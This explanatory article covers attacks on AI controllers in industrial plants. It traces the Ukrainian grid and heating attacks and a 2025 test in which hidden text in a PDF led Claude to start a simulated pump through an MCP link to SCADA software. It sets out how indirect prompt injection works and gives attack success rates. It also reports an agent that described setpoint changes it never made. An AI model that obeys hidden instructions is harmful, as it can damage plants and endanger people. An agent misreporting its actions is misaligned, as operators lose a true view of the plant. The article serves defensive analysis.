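# Attacks on AI controllers in industry and infrastructure, and how they reach physical processes

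## AI controllers and the trust they depend on

An AI controller is an AI system whose output routes information, approves requests or issues commands that affect a physical process, such as the operation of a chemical reactor, a water network, a power grid or a factory's air supply. Operators of such systems have used machine-learning models to predict faults for many years. More recently, they have begun using large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind chatbots, to read plant data, interpret alarms and, in some installations, change the settings of running equipment. An attacker who corrupts an AI controller, or something it relies on, may gain influence over pumps, valves and breakers without breaking into the machines themselves. The attacker's influence depends on the data the controller receives, the actions it can take and the checks between its output and the equipment.

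### One chain, from sensor to actuator

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLMs change settings on a running test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries air for a chamber with the kind of equipment used in industrial dry rooms, and their installation contains all the usual links.

The chain begins with sensors, which measure dew point, temperature and airflow. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed cycle, compares the readings with a setpoint, the target value a controller tries to hold. It then adjusts the actuators, the devices that act on the process, which here include electric heaters and a humidifier. The supervisory control system (SCADA), the software people use to watch and command a plant or network from a distance, sits above the PLC. A server beside the plant logs all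 measurements about every 15 seconds and hosts an AI agent, software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools. The agent reads the log and proposes a new setpoint. A safety gate, a check outside the AI system, must approve the value before it reaches the PLC. The gate then writes the value, reads it back and records the command, and the PLC drives the equipment towards the new target.

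Engineers call all of this operational technology (OT), meaning the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), treats the control loop as the basic unit. The loop runs from sensor to controller to actuator and back through the process to the sensor. A cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, and loops can be nested so that one supplies the setpoint, or target value, for another. An agent that changes setpoints occupies the outermost loop and moves a valve only indirectly, by changing the target that faster loops work towards.

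Larger designs divide the agent's work among several components. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant, built at Imperial College London, in which separate modules monitor the process, diagnose faults, look up plant knowledge, plan a response and propose an action. Another program passes the results along, acting as an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns tasks to other agents and passes messages between them).

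### The Purdue levels

Industrial engineers commonly sort plant equipment with the Purdue model, a hierarchy from the machinery at level 0 to the company's business networks at level 5. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, map uses of AI onto these levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

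| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
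| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and archives of plant data | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Corporate IT | AI agents and LLMs for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models thus dominate levels 0 to 3, while LLMs mostly work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The document, which is voluntary guidance, described typical practice in December 2025. Experiments have since placed LLMs at lower levels. Joo and Kim's agent wrote setpoints to a working PLC, which put a language model at the supervisory levels, where the table mainly lists predictive models. This matters because an LLM may read documents, messages and search results as well as sensor values, and an outsider can reach it through any of these.

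### Advising, routing, approving and commanding

An AI controller's possible effects on a process depend on its authority, meaning the actions it may take or approve. It advises when it gives a person a recommendation or forecast, such as that a generator will fail within a month. It routes when it determines who or what receives an alarm, reading or request. It approves when it allows another component's action to proceed, and it commands when its output changes a setpoint or starts a machine.

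*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a system that separates proposing commands from approving them. An LLM can propose new setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A rule-based gate checks each proposal against nine fixed constraints and admits or blocks it before the ordinary controllers respond.

Some designs also use an AI model to approve commands. Vyas and Mercangöz compared ways of checking commands across twenty fault scenarios. With the smallest of their four language models, the plant stopped 13 times when the only check was whether a command could run, 7 times when fixed rules screened the commands, and 15 times when a language model judged them. The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to show that the judge did harm, but the judge did not protect the plant as the rules did. Attackers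 can also try to deceive the approving model.

An AI model that only gives advice still controls a process if people or software act on that advice automatically. If a scheduling program books a shutdown every time a maintenance model forecasts a failure, the forecast determines when the machine stops. An operator who accepts every recommendation gives the model the same control. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose manual skills and miss safety information that the AI has missed. They distinguish passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing change procedure, from active systems, which influence control directly and in which "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

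Agents can come to depend on each other in a similar way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four allied countries, describes a scenario in which an organisation sets up an agent to handle purchasing and other agents gradually begin to rely on its outputs. The purchasing agent's authority grows as more components act on those outputs, even though nobody decides to enlarge it.

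### Four kinds of trust

In a trust relationship, one component acts on another's data, identity or approval without checking it independently. No plant can run without these relationships, because a PLC can get a humidity reading only from a sensor. Attacks on AI controllers exploit four of them.

Trust in data is the most familiar kind. In one incident at the Korean plant, a return-air humidity reading held at 0% triggered a cascade of equipment stops. Joo and Kim do not describe an attack, but someone able to falsify that reading could have stopped the same equipment. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) surveys how generative models can fabricate physically consistent sensor readings or clone an operator's voice. Because a plausible reading may therefore be false, the paper recommends relying more on provenance, the record of where data or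 an instruction came from. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as though it were an instruction.

People and programs also use an agent's own reports as data. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the agent described setpoint changes that it had never made. In one of these runs, although nobody had attacked it, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. An operator who relied only on these reports would have been wrong about the plant's state for hours.

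Trust in identity means acting on a message because of who appears to have sent it. Agents usually prove their identity with secret keys or tokens, which intruders can steal, particularly where an organisation never changes them or shares one among several agents. ASD's ACSC points out that an intruder with a trusted agent's credentials can carry out sensitive operations and leave records that look legitimate.

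A delegated instruction is one that an agent carries out because another agent passed it on. The receiving agent may know who sent the task but be unable to tell whether the sender had any right to ask. Hatami and colleagues describe how a compromised agent that cannot reach a tool can delegate the job to a peer that can, and so get around the isolation between them. The peer becomes a confused deputy, a component induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

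The remaining kind is trust in an earlier approval. ASD's ACSC warns that if a system checks permissions only when it starts up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer appropriate. Its example concerns customer accounts. In a plant, an approval can go out of date even when everyone's permissions stay the same, because conditions in the process change. An engineer may sensibly approve a higher flow while two pumps are available, but the same change may be a mistake an hour later if one has failed. Joo and Kim's gate deals with part of this problem by checking every command anew, including whether a person has recently written to the plant.

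### Why a valid command can be unsafe

A command can come from the right agent, carry the right credentials and ask for a value inside the permitted range, and still push the process towards danger, because authentication and range checks do not take account of what the plant is doing at that moment. Vyas and Mercangöz state that the setpoint limits in their simulated plant "do not guarantee" that the process will stay within safe operating limits.

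Their distillation column illustrates the point. Vapour rises to a condenser, where cooling water turns it back into liquid. The pressure P at the top of the column changes according to

dP/dt = (V − F) / C

where V is the rate at which vapour arrives, F is the rate at which it condenses, and C is the column's capacity to absorb extra vapour. While the condenser is healthy, F keeps pace with V and the pressure holds steady. If the cooling deteriorates, F reaches a ceiling, and any command that keeps V above that ceiling raises the pressure for as long as it stands. A request for more throughput may be routine one day and hasten an emergency shutdown the next, with the same sender and the same number in it. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single action among those they evaluated that would have recovered the plant.

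A valid command may also fail to produce the physical effect an attacker wants. *PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on real PLCs, gives several reasons: the written value may be irrelevant to the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or the change may not be enough to sustain a physical condition. Access to a controller is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a demonstrated change in the process.

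AI controllers also issue unsuitable commands when no one is attacking them. Joo and Kim's safety gate refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not permit, nine would have exceeded a limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. The researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could use, so the gate would probably refuse a smaller share of a fully briefed agent's commands. Even so, anyone looking for an attack in a log of such commands would have to distinguish it from many ordinary errors.

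Gates can interfere with normal operation. In Rosenthal's tests, 534 of 590 interventions occurred because the column's normal operating specification lay right on a safety limit, so even a well-behaved controller could not operate. The same gate corrected 318 actively harmful proposals.

### Safety systems and the time a process allows

Many chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits. It responds to the condition of the process, regardless of which command caused it, so a corrupted agent elsewhere should not disable it if the two are truly separate. Designers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically apart from ordinary control, but NIST notes that some modern versions communicate with the control system, and a single device may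 combine both functions.

Vyas and Mercangöz set out the order of authority. The ordinary controllers calculate a command, a supervisory request from an operator or agent may modify it, the safety system may override the result, and the actuator then responds as far as it physically can. Agents in their simulated plant cannot alter the shutdown limits or bypass the overrides. However, a faulty valve may respond only partially when the safety system orders a vent to open fully. The simulation also favors the safety system by letting its logic read the true state of the process, whereas a real system depends on its own sensors.

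Even a safe shutdown is expensive. When no agent intervened, 18 of the 20 simulated fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, at a combined cost of $399,000 under the assumed prices. Some attackers want an outage, and a safety system can cause one by responding to a dangerous condition as intended.

Physical inertia largely determines whether anyone can step in before that point. At the Korean plant, the dew point took 15 to 21 minutes to enter its target band after the agent's first accepted command. The chamber temperature has a time constant of about three hours, so it takes roughly that long to complete two-thirds of an eventual change. An attentive operator there could notice a bad setpoint and reverse it. By contrast, Hatami and colleagues cite a protective relay on a power grid that works on a 4-millisecond cycle, which is too fast for a human to review each decision. Designers of slower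 processes use the extra time by setting alarms to sound before the safety system acts. Operators benefit from that time only if they see true readings, and a progress report invented by an agent could delay their response for much of it.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to any incident of this kind: what a component trusted without checking, what authority that trust granted, what the physical process did, and what stopped the incident or could have stopped it.

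In one of the faults simulated in OperAItor, a pressure sensor on the reactor reads too low, and the ordinary controller relies on that reading. It closes the hydrogen vent to bring the apparent pressure back up, so the real pressure climbs. The safety system measures pressure independently and can order the vent open again. If it relied on the same faulty sensor, it would miss the rise.

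## Power and heating attacks in Ukraine, 2015 to 2024

Four attacks on Ukrainian energy companies between 2015 and 2024 show what happens to physical equipment when attackers take over its controls. None involved an AI controller. In each, intruders reached equipment that staff or simple programs normally command, and sent it instructions that it accepted as genuine.

In the three attacks on the power grid, the attackers mainly sent commands to open circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect a line or a whole substation. Utilities often open breakers for maintenance and repairs, so a control system that checks only whether a command is valid cannot distinguish an attack from routine work.

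### 2015: intruders at the operators' screens

On 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity distribution company in western Ukraine saw the cursors on their control screens move by themselves and begin opening breakers. Their mice and keyboards had stopped working. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public evidence, puts the first cursor movements at about 3:30 pm. Roughly five minutes later, intruders attacked a second company, Kyivoblenergo, by connecting their own copy of the control software to its servers. Half an hour after that, they took over the screens at a third company. Staff who could not intervene filmed what was happening.

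The intruders had been preparing for months. They probably used phishing emails to get into the companies' office networks, possibly as early as May 2014. They then stole employees' passwords and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote connections, which apparently did not require a second proof of identity. US investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations and concluded, in CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, that "multiple external humans" had operated the breakers remotely. The investigators could not examine the technical evidence, but the interviews were consistent with each other and with the documents they saw.

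The attackers exploited the way the control system identified dispatchers. It treated anyone with a valid password or access to a logged-in workstation as a dispatcher, with the authority to disconnect many substations.

About 225,000 customers lost power. Sources differ on how many substations were lost. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives at least 27 and adds that the true number is probably higher. Idaho National Laboratory gives at least 57. The larger figure is more plausible because Kyivoblenergo alone reported losing 30.

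SANS and E-ISAC attribute the blackout to people using the companies' control systems directly, rather than to the malicious software that early reports blamed. None of the malicious software found on the companies' computers could have opened a breaker, though it helped the intruders get in and later made repair harder. After opening the breakers, the intruders corrupted the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, which cut off at least 16 substations from remote control. They also erased computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with automated calls. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the calls kept Kyivoblenergo from learning where the power was out, while SANS and E-ISAC came to think they were mainly meant to frustrate customers.

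The companies took their supervisory systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to operate the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, and in three at Kyivoblenergo. More than two months later, staff were still operating breakers manually because they could not control them remotely.

Some of the defences that SANS and E-ISAC recommended would limit what an attacker could do from a hijacked workstation. For example, an operator might have to confirm each command, or a workstation might control only the breakers in one area. They warned that an attacker who met such limits might bypass the operator's screen and send commands straight to the equipment, as intruders did a year later.

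### 2016: breakers opened on a timer

On 17 December 2016, attackers targeted a transmission substation outside Kyiv belonging to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. This time a program, which researchers call Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, sent the commands. It was the first publicly known malicious software built to attack a power grid.

In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018) used logs and forensic data from the incident to work out how the program got there. Slowik was then an analyst at Dragos, an industrial security company. The intruders were in the office network by October. On 1 December they created accounts on a machine connected to both the office and control networks. From 12 December they worked outwards from database servers and tried a single administrator's password on more than 100 machines. They copied the attack program into place only at the end of this period. Before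 that, they did almost everything themselves, using stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools.

After installation, the program waited until a time written into its code, then sent breaker commands in the communication formats that the substation equipment used. Slowik calls this delivering the impact "semi-autonomously". The equipment treated any correctly formed command from a machine on the control network as a command from the operator. According to T&D World's *Report Released on Malware Designed to Attack Electric Grids*, which summarises Dragos's findings, the program could repeat its commands in an endless loop. A breaker would then stay open even if the control room tried to close it.

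In the 2016 attack, the substation lost power at 23:53. Ukrenergo switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to slides for a conference talk (Slowik, 2018). Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes outages in Kyiv and the surrounding region that lasted just over an hour.

The program also had a component that erased configuration files and crashed the computers it ran on, so operators could not monitor or control the substation through them. Accounts disagree about when this component ran. Idaho National Laboratory places it just before midnight, close to the start of the blackout, and describes staff restoring power without a complete view of the system. Slowik found a two-hour delay in the samples he examined. If that delay applied at the substation, power was probably back before the computers crashed, and the crews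 had more information during the restoration than Idaho National Laboratory's account implies.

Another component targeted four protective relays, which watch the current in a line and automatically open a breaker if it becomes dangerous. It failed because a programming mistake sent its messages to the wrong addresses. Dragos later argued that this failed stage was the real purpose of the attack. *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) sets out this reading, in which the intruders expected engineers to hurry to switch the station back on by hand. If they did so with the relays silently disabled and the computers dead, a surge of current could have wrecked a transformer or injured someone.

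The theory explains why anyone would build such an elaborate program for a one-hour blackout, but it is inferred from the order of the steps. Backup relays might have prevented the damage even if the messages had arrived, and the Dragos analysts said they could not work out the consequences without fully understanding Ukrenergo's safety systems. Greenberg groups the program with Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges in Iran, and Triton, which targeted a safety instrumented system in Saudi Arabia, as code apparently designed to cause physical damage.

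### 2022: the supervisory software as a deputy

In October 2022 intruders caused a blackout using functions that came with the victim's supervisory software, rather than a program built to attack the grid. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the investigation by Mandiant, a security company that responded to the incident.

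The intruders were in the victim's network by June and may have had access to the supervisory system for up to three months. They reached it through the software that hosted it as a virtual machine. The victim was running a version of the supervisory software that its maker no longer supported, and which by default let programs pass commands into the system. The maker had turned that setting off in newer versions since 2014. On 10 October the intruders used one of the supervisory software's own utilities to run a file of instructions. The server would then have relayed the commands to the substations as it would an operator's.

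The intruders used the software as a confused deputy, exploiting its authority over the substations. The server accepted the file without checking who had written it, and the substations accepted the server's commands.

Proska and colleagues could not recover the file, but they conclude that it probably commanded the breakers to open, because an unplanned outage followed and the software can do this. The blackout coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. It lasted less than a day, according to SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year*. The Mandiant account does not say how many customers lost power or how the utility restored it, so the 2022 attack is weak evidence about the scale of such attacks or the value of manual operation.

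The intruders may have needed as little as two months to develop this method, and they left out most of the supporting sabotage used in 2015 and 2016. Two days after the blackout, they wiped computers on the office network but not the supervisory system, even though it held traces of their work. Proska and colleagues suspect that different teams had failed to coordinate.

### 2024: false temperatures in Lviv

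An attack on a district heating company in Lviv, from late on 22 January 2024 into the next day, corrupted the measurements the heating system depended on. Security Affairs' *FrostyGoop ICS malware targets Ukraine*, which quotes the Dragos investigation, reports that the intruders had entered through a vulnerable router in April 2023. They could move from the router to other systems because the company had not separated its networks well.

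The attackers then sent commands that changed values in the heating controllers. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) classes these as legitimate commands in the controllers' usual communication format. According to Dragos, the altered values produced false temperature readings, so the system misjudged the real conditions and the actuators that should have supplied heat did not switch on. The water going to people's homes cooled. As with the faulty pressure sensor in the simulated reactor, the control logic worked correctly but relied on false data.

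FrostyGoop, a program discovered later in 2024, can send such commands. Dragos believes the intruders probably used it in Lviv, partly because a configuration file associated with it contained the network address of a controller of the same make. The evidence that they used FrostyGoop is less direct than the evidence that someone tampered with the controllers.

Dragos wrote that the facility fed more than 600 apartment buildings at the time, and that fixing the problem took almost two days, in sub-zero weather. Press accounts commonly go further, reporting that 600 buildings went without heat for two days. The mayor, Andriy Sadovyi, described a smaller outage soon after the attack. Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*, written for a Ukrainian news agency, reported him as saying that some residents of one district had lost heat and hot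 water overnight, and that heating had already returned while hot water was 30% restored.

These statements can both be true if 600 is the number of buildings connected to the facility and two days is how long repairs took. Residents of many buildings may then have been cold for much less than two days. The mayor was also speaking early, while the cause was still under investigation, and had reasons to reassure people. A fair estimate of the harm is between one district without heat for a night and 600 buildings without heat for nearly two days.

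### What staff could see, and what they could do by hand

In 2015, the operators' screens at first correctly showed breakers opening, but the operators had lost the ability to intervene. They lost the view as well once the intruders cut the links to the substations. In 2016, staff faced a substation that had switched off without their input, equipment that might not respond to remote commands, and computers that failed at some point during the night. In Lviv, the readings were false. Trout Software's *FrostyGoop Malware Report* quotes a press account that the intruders also replaced the controllers' internal software with an older version that lacked monitoring, but it notes a conflicting account based on Ukrainian official sources.

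False readings are harder to deal with than a moving cursor. Operators who see breakers open without permission know at once that something is wrong and roughly where, but if a false temperature reading looks plausible, they have to learn from another source, such as a resident's call, that the radiators are cold. That may have lengthened the repair in Lviv, but the repair times alone cannot prove it because the cases differ in many other ways, including the equipment and the number of sites.

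Engineers restored power manually in both 2015 and 2016. An engineer at a substation can operate a breaker without going through the control room, its passwords or its network, so manual operation avoids every trust relationship the intruders had abused. The speed of recovery depended heavily on how many substations engineers had to visit. Ukrenergo had one substation to restore and began within half an hour, while the three distribution companies had dozens across their regions and took hours.

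Recovering this way requires staff who know how to do the work and can reach the site, equipment that is still intact, and working protective devices to guard against mistakes made while switching the power back on. In 2016, the malware component that targeted the protective relays failed. Had it worked, it would have removed that last protection, and the crews might not have known. After the 2015 attack, CISA advised companies to rehearse plans for running or shutting down their equipment safely even if an intruder has turned the control system against them. Such a plan should include checking the protective devices before anyone closes a breaker.

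Manual skills also fade without use. The Ukrainian companies still had staff who could run substations by hand, and could keep doing so for months. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI lose such skills. That loss would affect recovery from an attack as well as daily operation. The published findings on Lviv do not explain what technicians did during those two days, so it is less clear how much manual control would help a heating network.

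### Which steps still needed a person

People planned and prepared all four attacks. Software took over, to differing degrees, in the final stages.

| Attack | Steps that people carried out | Steps that ran automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, three distribution companies | Entering the networks, learning three different control systems, opening the breakers | Calls to the call centre, timed erasure of computers, scheduled loss of backup power |
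| 2016, Kyiv transmission substation | Entering the networks, finding the right machines, installing and setting up the program | Opening the breakers at a set time, erasing computers, the failed attempt on the relays |
| 2022, substations in one Ukrainian city | Entering the networks, preparing the file of instructions, choosing when to run it | Passing the commands to the substations, erasing office computers at a scheduled time |
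| 2024, Lviv heating | Entering through the router, reaching the controllers | Probably sending the commands; withholding heat in response to the false readings |

Automation let the attackers act faster and at set times. In 2015, several people needed about an hour to open the breakers at 57 or more substations. The 2016 program could act from several machines at the same moment without anyone controlling it. Its makers had prepared a second round for 20 December before seeing the results of the first.

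The 2016 attackers gave up the ability to adjust during the attack. In 2015, the intruders found a different control system at each company and adapted their method to it. The relay component used in 2016 had a fixed list of addresses that nobody could have corrected while it ran, and it used those addresses incorrectly. Slowik calls the component "effectively useless" for that reason. A person sending the same messages might have noticed that the relays were not responding and tried again.

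The intruders in 2022 used simpler tools than in 2016 and relied on the victim's software to do the specialised work, so there was no steady move towards autonomous weapons. In every case, people still had to find a way in, understand the plant and choose when to attack, which took months. The attack itself took minutes or hours, so defenders had far more time to detect the preparation.

### How far the comparison goes

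The controllers in these attacks followed fixed logic. A breaker opened when it received a correctly formed command, and a heating controller compared a temperature with a target. Neither could read an email or a maintenance report, so writing one could not influence them. An attacker had to send an exact message to a particular device, which explains the long intrusions before each attack. An AI controller that reads documents can give attackers a shorter route, through text that outsiders can write. The Ukrainian attacks provide no evidence of how often that route would work.

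Fixed logic also helped the attackers, because it is predictable. A command has the same effect on a breaker whenever the breaker is in the same condition, so attackers can usefully rehearse. SANS and E-ISAC are confident that the 2015 intruders tested their tools beforehand, probably on similar equipment of their own. A language model may answer the same input differently, so an attack that worked in rehearsal could still fail in the real attack.

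The sample is small and unusual. Investigators link the three power attacks to Sandworm, a group that works for Russian military intelligence, and few criminals could spend as much time and money on one blackout. Investigators also study attacks with visible effects more closely than intrusions without them, which makes access look more likely to lead to a blackout than it probably is.

The evidence applies most directly to what happens after a command leaves the controller. Opening a breaker disconnects the same customers whether an intruder moved a cursor or an AI agent acted on a forged message, and an engineer can close it by hand in either case. Finding the cause would be harder with an AI agent. Staff in 2015 could see an intruder at work on their screens, but an agent acting on a forged message would send the command from its usual account and in its usual format, possibly with a reasonable-sounding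 explanation.

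## A document that switched on a simulated pump, 2025

In July 2025 a blogger who writes about OT security under the name veganmosfet asked an AI assistant to summarise a document. The assistant wrote the summary and then, following an instruction hidden in the document, sent a command to start a pump. The pump existed only in a mock-up of plant control software that the blogger had built for the test.

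The assistant was Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, veganmosfet describes linking it to the mock-up with real open-source software that normally connects AI models to WinCC V8, a SCADA product from Siemens. The software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools and data. *WinCC V8 MCP Server* (Vogler, 2025) lists about 40 tools that a model can call through the software. Nearly all of them read data such as alarms and archived measurements, but two write new values into the control system. Vogler, who developed the software, warns that it is not hardened for production use.

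### The test and the story

The blog post contains two accounts that a reader could mistake for one. The first describes the test on the mock-up. The second, headed "The Story", describes an engineer who uses Claude both to work with the plant and to handle email. The engineer asks Claude for a summary of a PDF that looks like a request for a pay rise. The main factory pump then starts at a stage of production when it should be off, and damages several machines.

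The author invented the engineer, the factory and the damage. The author mentions only in this story that the engineer had earlier clicked "always accept", so Claude no longer asked before changing a value.

The test therefore provides evidence that a document can lead to a command, but not that the command would affect a physical process. The mock-up was simple software with no machinery attached. In a real plant, the PLC's own logic might overwrite the value, or an interlock might keep the pump off. The hidden sentence also used the control system's name for the pump, which an outsider might not know.

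### From a hidden sentence to a valid command

The hidden sentence was an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read. The attacker needs no access to the user or the model, as Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*.

In this case the text arrived in an email attachment, which anyone can send. The extra sentence was in small white letters on a white background, so a person who opened the PDF would have noticed only the salary request, but Claude read both.

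The sentence then entered Claude's context, the text a model uses to produce its next output. The context also held the user's request and the descriptions of the WinCC tools. Software can label each part with its origin, but the model does not reliably follow the labels. The programmer Simon Willison describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in which a passage's style influenced models more than the labels showing where it came from.

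At this point the worst likely outcome was a strange summary. The attack could reach the plant only because Claude also had a tool for writing values. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, identifies this as a general gap in which unvetted material can influence tools with extensive privileges. In the story, the engineer's standing approval removed the last chance for a person to stop the command.

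A real control system would have received the command as a correctly formed request from an authorised account, because Vogler's software logs in to WinCC with a username and password and reuses those credentials for later requests. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) likewise notes that, in MCP generally, injected text can steer an agent without breaking any surface-level access control.

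The sender of the PDF could not write to the control system, but Claude could, which made Claude a confused deputy. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as an authority mismatch, in which a source with no right to direct an agent influences what it does. The supervisory server in the 2022 Ukrainian blackout was also a confused deputy, but the intruders had to break into the utility's network first, whereas someone attacking an assistant that reads email needs only its user's email address.

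### Six models and the same pump

In November 2025 the blogger veganmosfet repeated the experiment with a web page instead of the PDF. *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* describes a small agent with tools for fetching a page, reading a file, and reading or changing values in a new SCADA mock-up. The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a page containing invisible text. The attack succeeded if the agent then set the simulated pump to "on".

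The attack succeeded with all six models. Anyone can download and run four of them: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax's M2. The same hidden text worked on all four, although the largest had more than fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a text written specifically for it, and GPT-5 took the most effort.

Two written precautions failed. The agent's standing instructions were to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the description of the writing tool included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. The blogger later asked the models why they had not sought permission. Their replies contained apologies, and GPT-5's included a promise to make no more changes without clear authorisation.

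The experiment shows that each model could be fooled, but not how often, because the author rewrote the text until it worked and gives no success rates. The agent also had no permission checks, so the results don't show whether a confirmation box would have helped.

### How often the attacks work in 2026

Developers have since trained models to resist these attacks, and some publish the results in system cards, documents that report a model's safety tests. Outside testers also publish figures. The figures below come from VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a summary of the Claude Fable 5 card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last of these presents a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July.

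| Model and task | Protection | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | None | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | None | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | Added safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Not specified | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
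| Claude Fable 5, coding | Not specified | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | None | 19.03% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | Automatic review of actions | 5.83% | Anthropic |
| Recent Claude models, mixed tasks | None | 0.09% on average | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, mixed tasks | Automatic review of actions | 0 of 720 attempts | Anthropic |

Newer models are much harder to fool than those in the 2025 experiments. However, Anthropic commissioned the July comparison, in which its own products did best. The test also left out some safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI both build into their browser tools, and OpenAI updated its automatic review before Anthropic published the results. None of the figures comes from a test on plant control software.

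A low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 5.83%, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. A system with a true rate of 0.4% would show zero successes in 720 attempts about one time in twenty, so that result does not establish a rate of zero. Against such a system, 100 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one success.

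The results for Opus 4.6 show that real attempts are not fully independent. On the graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in only 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one success in 25 attempts would be almost certain. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, so the formula overstates the risk when p is an average over easy and hard cases. But attackers who learn from their failures may do better than the formula predicts.

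For an assistant that reads a plant's email, n is the number of hostile messages it opens. Each takes the sender almost no effort, and if one fails, the only trace may be a normal summary.

How well an assistant resists attack depends as much on the setting as on the model. Willison describes a public contest in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded, although attacks on the same model often worked when it used a graphical interface. Willison took the contest result as a sign of progress, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

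An attack from August 2026 supports his caution. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Opus 5 to run malicious code in about 80% of attempts, in the same automatic review mode that had stopped every attack in July. Claude ran an innocent-looking program that loaded a malicious file. As Willison later acknowledged, this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction hidden in a web page. In a few runs, the automatic review allowed the malicious program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. The pump blogger also had some success against a newer model, and *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports diverting Claude Fable 5 in some of ten trials.

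### How the story became an accident

In 2026 a podcast presented the pump story as a real event. The description of Embedded AI's *The Agentic AI Reckoning* places the event at an industrial facility, says "the damage was physical," and treats it as part of the "forensic record" for the first quarter of that year.

The details in the podcast's description match the 2025 blog post too closely for coincidence. In both, an engineer uses the same agent to summarise documents and to write to the SCADA system, and a PDF then starts a pump through Claude and an MCP connection. Both describe the same two ways of hiding the text. The podcast's description doesn't name a plant, victim or investigator, or cite a report.

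Someone most likely mistook the invented story for a case report and passed it on with a later date. The mistake is easy to make because the post's author never states that the story is invented, asks in the next heading what happened, and mentions the mock-up only in the introduction. It is unknown whether the podcast's makers misread the post themselves or relied on another retelling.

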